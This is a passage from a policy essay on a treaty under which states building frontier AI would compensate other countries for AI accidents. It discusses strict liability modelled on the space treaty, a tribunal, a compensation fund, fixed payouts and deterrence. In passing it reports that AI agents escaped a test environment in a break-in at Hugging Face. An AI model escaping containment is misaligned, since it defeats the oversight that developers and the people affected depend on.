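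Dependence on the builder's technology could also discourage an injured government from claiming compensation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how states that control advanced chips could withhold them, and with them the most powerful AI systems, from countries that refuse to regulate AI. They could put the same pressure on a claimant. The bargain would increase this dependence, because a state that has given up building frontier AI has to obtain it from another country or company. Japan's experience in 1955 suggests that a dependent state may still ask for money, but accept less than it wants and agree not to call the payment a debt.

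States that build AI have a different reason to stay silent, because other countries could use the same rule against them. Britain reportedly had a similar worry about acid rain. A state without frontier AI has little to fear from a rule that covers only frontier systems, but a broader rule could apply to its own companies, for example if they adapted an American model into a medical chatbot that harmed patients abroad. Austria's decision not to claim after Chernobyl suggests, however, that even a state without this worry may not act.

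### Terms that would make a promise usable

Liability without fault would remove the argument over whether Washington had supervised its companies properly. States have already accepted such a rule in the space treaty, even for private activities. An AI treaty would need an equivalent of the launching state, which is harder to define when a company trains a model in one country, runs it in a second and sells it to a firm that modifies it in a third. The space treaty lets a victim claim the whole loss from any of several launching states, which then divide the cost among themselves. The country where the developer is based and the country where it trained the model could share liability in the same way.

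The drafters could not simply copy the space treaty's other terms. Wedenig argues in *The International Responsibility of States for AI-enabled Space Activities* that the treaty is not entirely suited to damage involving AI, even in space. The treaty's definition of damage also left Canada and the Soviet Union arguing about clean-up costs. An AI treaty should list the losses it covers, including lost income and the costs of investigation and reasonable precautions. Trout would still let a developer object that the victim had failed to limit the damage. It seems fair to let a state facing a claim raise the same objection, because governments would otherwise have less reason to keep backups.

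A standing tribunal would solve the problem of consent if states accepted its jurisdiction when they joined the treaty. Their consent would have to remain valid for any accident that happened before they withdrew, or a state could escape a claim by leaving. Governments should be able to claim without waiting for victims to sue the developer. The tribunal would also need access to evidence. METR has proposed that companies systematically record their agents' serious misbehaviour and that independent researchers investigate the worst cases or review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The treaty could make those records compulsory and let the judges draw inferences when the state facing the claim controls the evidence, as in the Corfu Channel case.

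A tribunal cannot force a powerful state to pay, so money set aside in advance may matter more. The builders could pay into a fund that the tribunal controlled, held where no single government could freeze it. The size of the fund would be hard to settle. Tran puts the three layers of cover in the revised Paris system for nuclear accidents at a total of at least €1.5 billion. Trout mentions $200 billion, more than a hundred times as much, as a level beyond which a higher limit would probably not make AI developers more careful. No government is likely to leave such a sum idle. A smaller fund could make the first payments, with insurers and the builder's government covering the rest.

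Paying a fixed amount when a defined event occurs would avoid most arguments about how much was lost. Suppose the treaty paid $5 per resident for each day that an accident stopped a country's main payment system. A country of 10 million people would receive $150 million after three days, regardless of its actual losses. Ministers would not need to prepare a large claim or accuse anyone of negligence. If payment were automatic, they would not have to decide whether to confront the builder either.

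Chernobyl shows how hard it is to choose what should trigger payment. A treaty that paid $10,000 for every square kilometre with more than 37,000 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre would have given Sweden $120 million and Austria $86 million. West Germany would have received nothing, despite its large payments to farmers, because it had no listed area above that level. Paying for food that the authorities withdrew would have covered West German farmers, but it would also have rewarded states such as Hesse for setting very strict limits, so governments would have had to agree on a limit beforehand.

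Trout suggests that a critical occurrence could be defined by its cost, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat or what it affects, such as critical infrastructure. The break-in at Hugging Face might meet a definition based on the type of failure, since agents escaped from a test environment, but probably not one based on cost or critical infrastructure. Trout's definition also includes events that could easily have been catastrophic, but paying for near misses would give developers a reason to hide them. A treaty could reduce the payment when the developer reports an accident promptly. Tying payment to a defined occurrence makes the loss easier to prove, but someone would still have to establish which system was responsible.

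### Why a leading AI state would refuse

The most obvious objection is that the country building the AI could owe an enormous sum for the mistakes of private companies. An American government could point out that the nuclear treaties still place liability on operators, and tell foreign victims to sue the developer.

The promise would also be mostly one-sided. Countries with reactors can at least expect protection from one another, but a state without frontier AI cannot cause the kind of accident the treaty covers. A state building frontier AI would be making the promise in return for other states' restraint, and it might think it could secure that restraint at lower cost by controlling the supply of chips. If China did not make the same promise, American developers would also complain of a cost their rivals avoided.

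Secrecy is another obstacle. If a tribunal could order OpenAI to hand over records, it might learn how the company's most advanced models work, or what they can do in a cyberattack. The builder might also fear false accusations, since a hostile government could run an American model itself and present the damage as an accident. Both risks would be smaller if experts accepted by both sides examined the evidence confidentially, but intelligence agencies would probably still object.

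These reasons are strong but not always decisive. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the space treaty even though they launched most of the world's satellites. They probably expected any damage to be small. A leading AI state might accept a similar promise if its liability were capped and the restraint it received in return were valuable enough. It would be much less likely to accept unlimited liability for a system that could disrupt a continent.

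States that give up frontier AI have reason to hesitate, because they may not be able to catch up if the builder breaks its word. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and in 1994 received written security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but Russia later invaded. Money would also be useless after the worst accidents. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that legal responsibility becomes moot if an AI system ends humanity. An assurance can therefore deal only with disasters that leave victims and a functioning government to pay them.

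### Whether an unused promise could deter

A promise that nobody has invoked might still make accidents less likely, because a government that expects to pay for them has a reason to inspect laboratories, require insurance and stop dangerous tests. A lack of claims might mean that the promise had prevented accidents.

How strongly a promise to pay for AI accidents encourages prevention depends on whether the AI's builder believes that victims would claim. Suppose an accident costing other countries $50 billion has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year. If the victims would certainly claim and recover everything, the promise has an expected cost of $500 million a year. If the builder thinks there is only a one in ten chance that they would claim, the expected cost falls to $50 million, and the builder has less reason to spend money on prevention. Automatic payments would help because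 the builder could not count on victims being reluctant to claim.

The evidence that the space treaty had a deterrent effect is mixed. After Cosmos 954, the Soviet Union resumed launching satellites with reactors, but its engineers changed the design so that a failing satellite could eject its reactor core, which would then burn up more completely in the atmosphere. They may have done this because of Canada's claim or the international criticism, or simply because the original system had failed.

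Compulsory insurance might deter more reliably, since a developer would pay premiums every year whether or not an accident happened. Trout expects insurers to inspect developers and press for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers have done in the United States. But insurers set premiums according to the claims they expect. If they thought foreign governments would not seek compensation, as none did after Chernobyl, they would charge little for covering harm abroad and have little reason to inspect developers for that risk.
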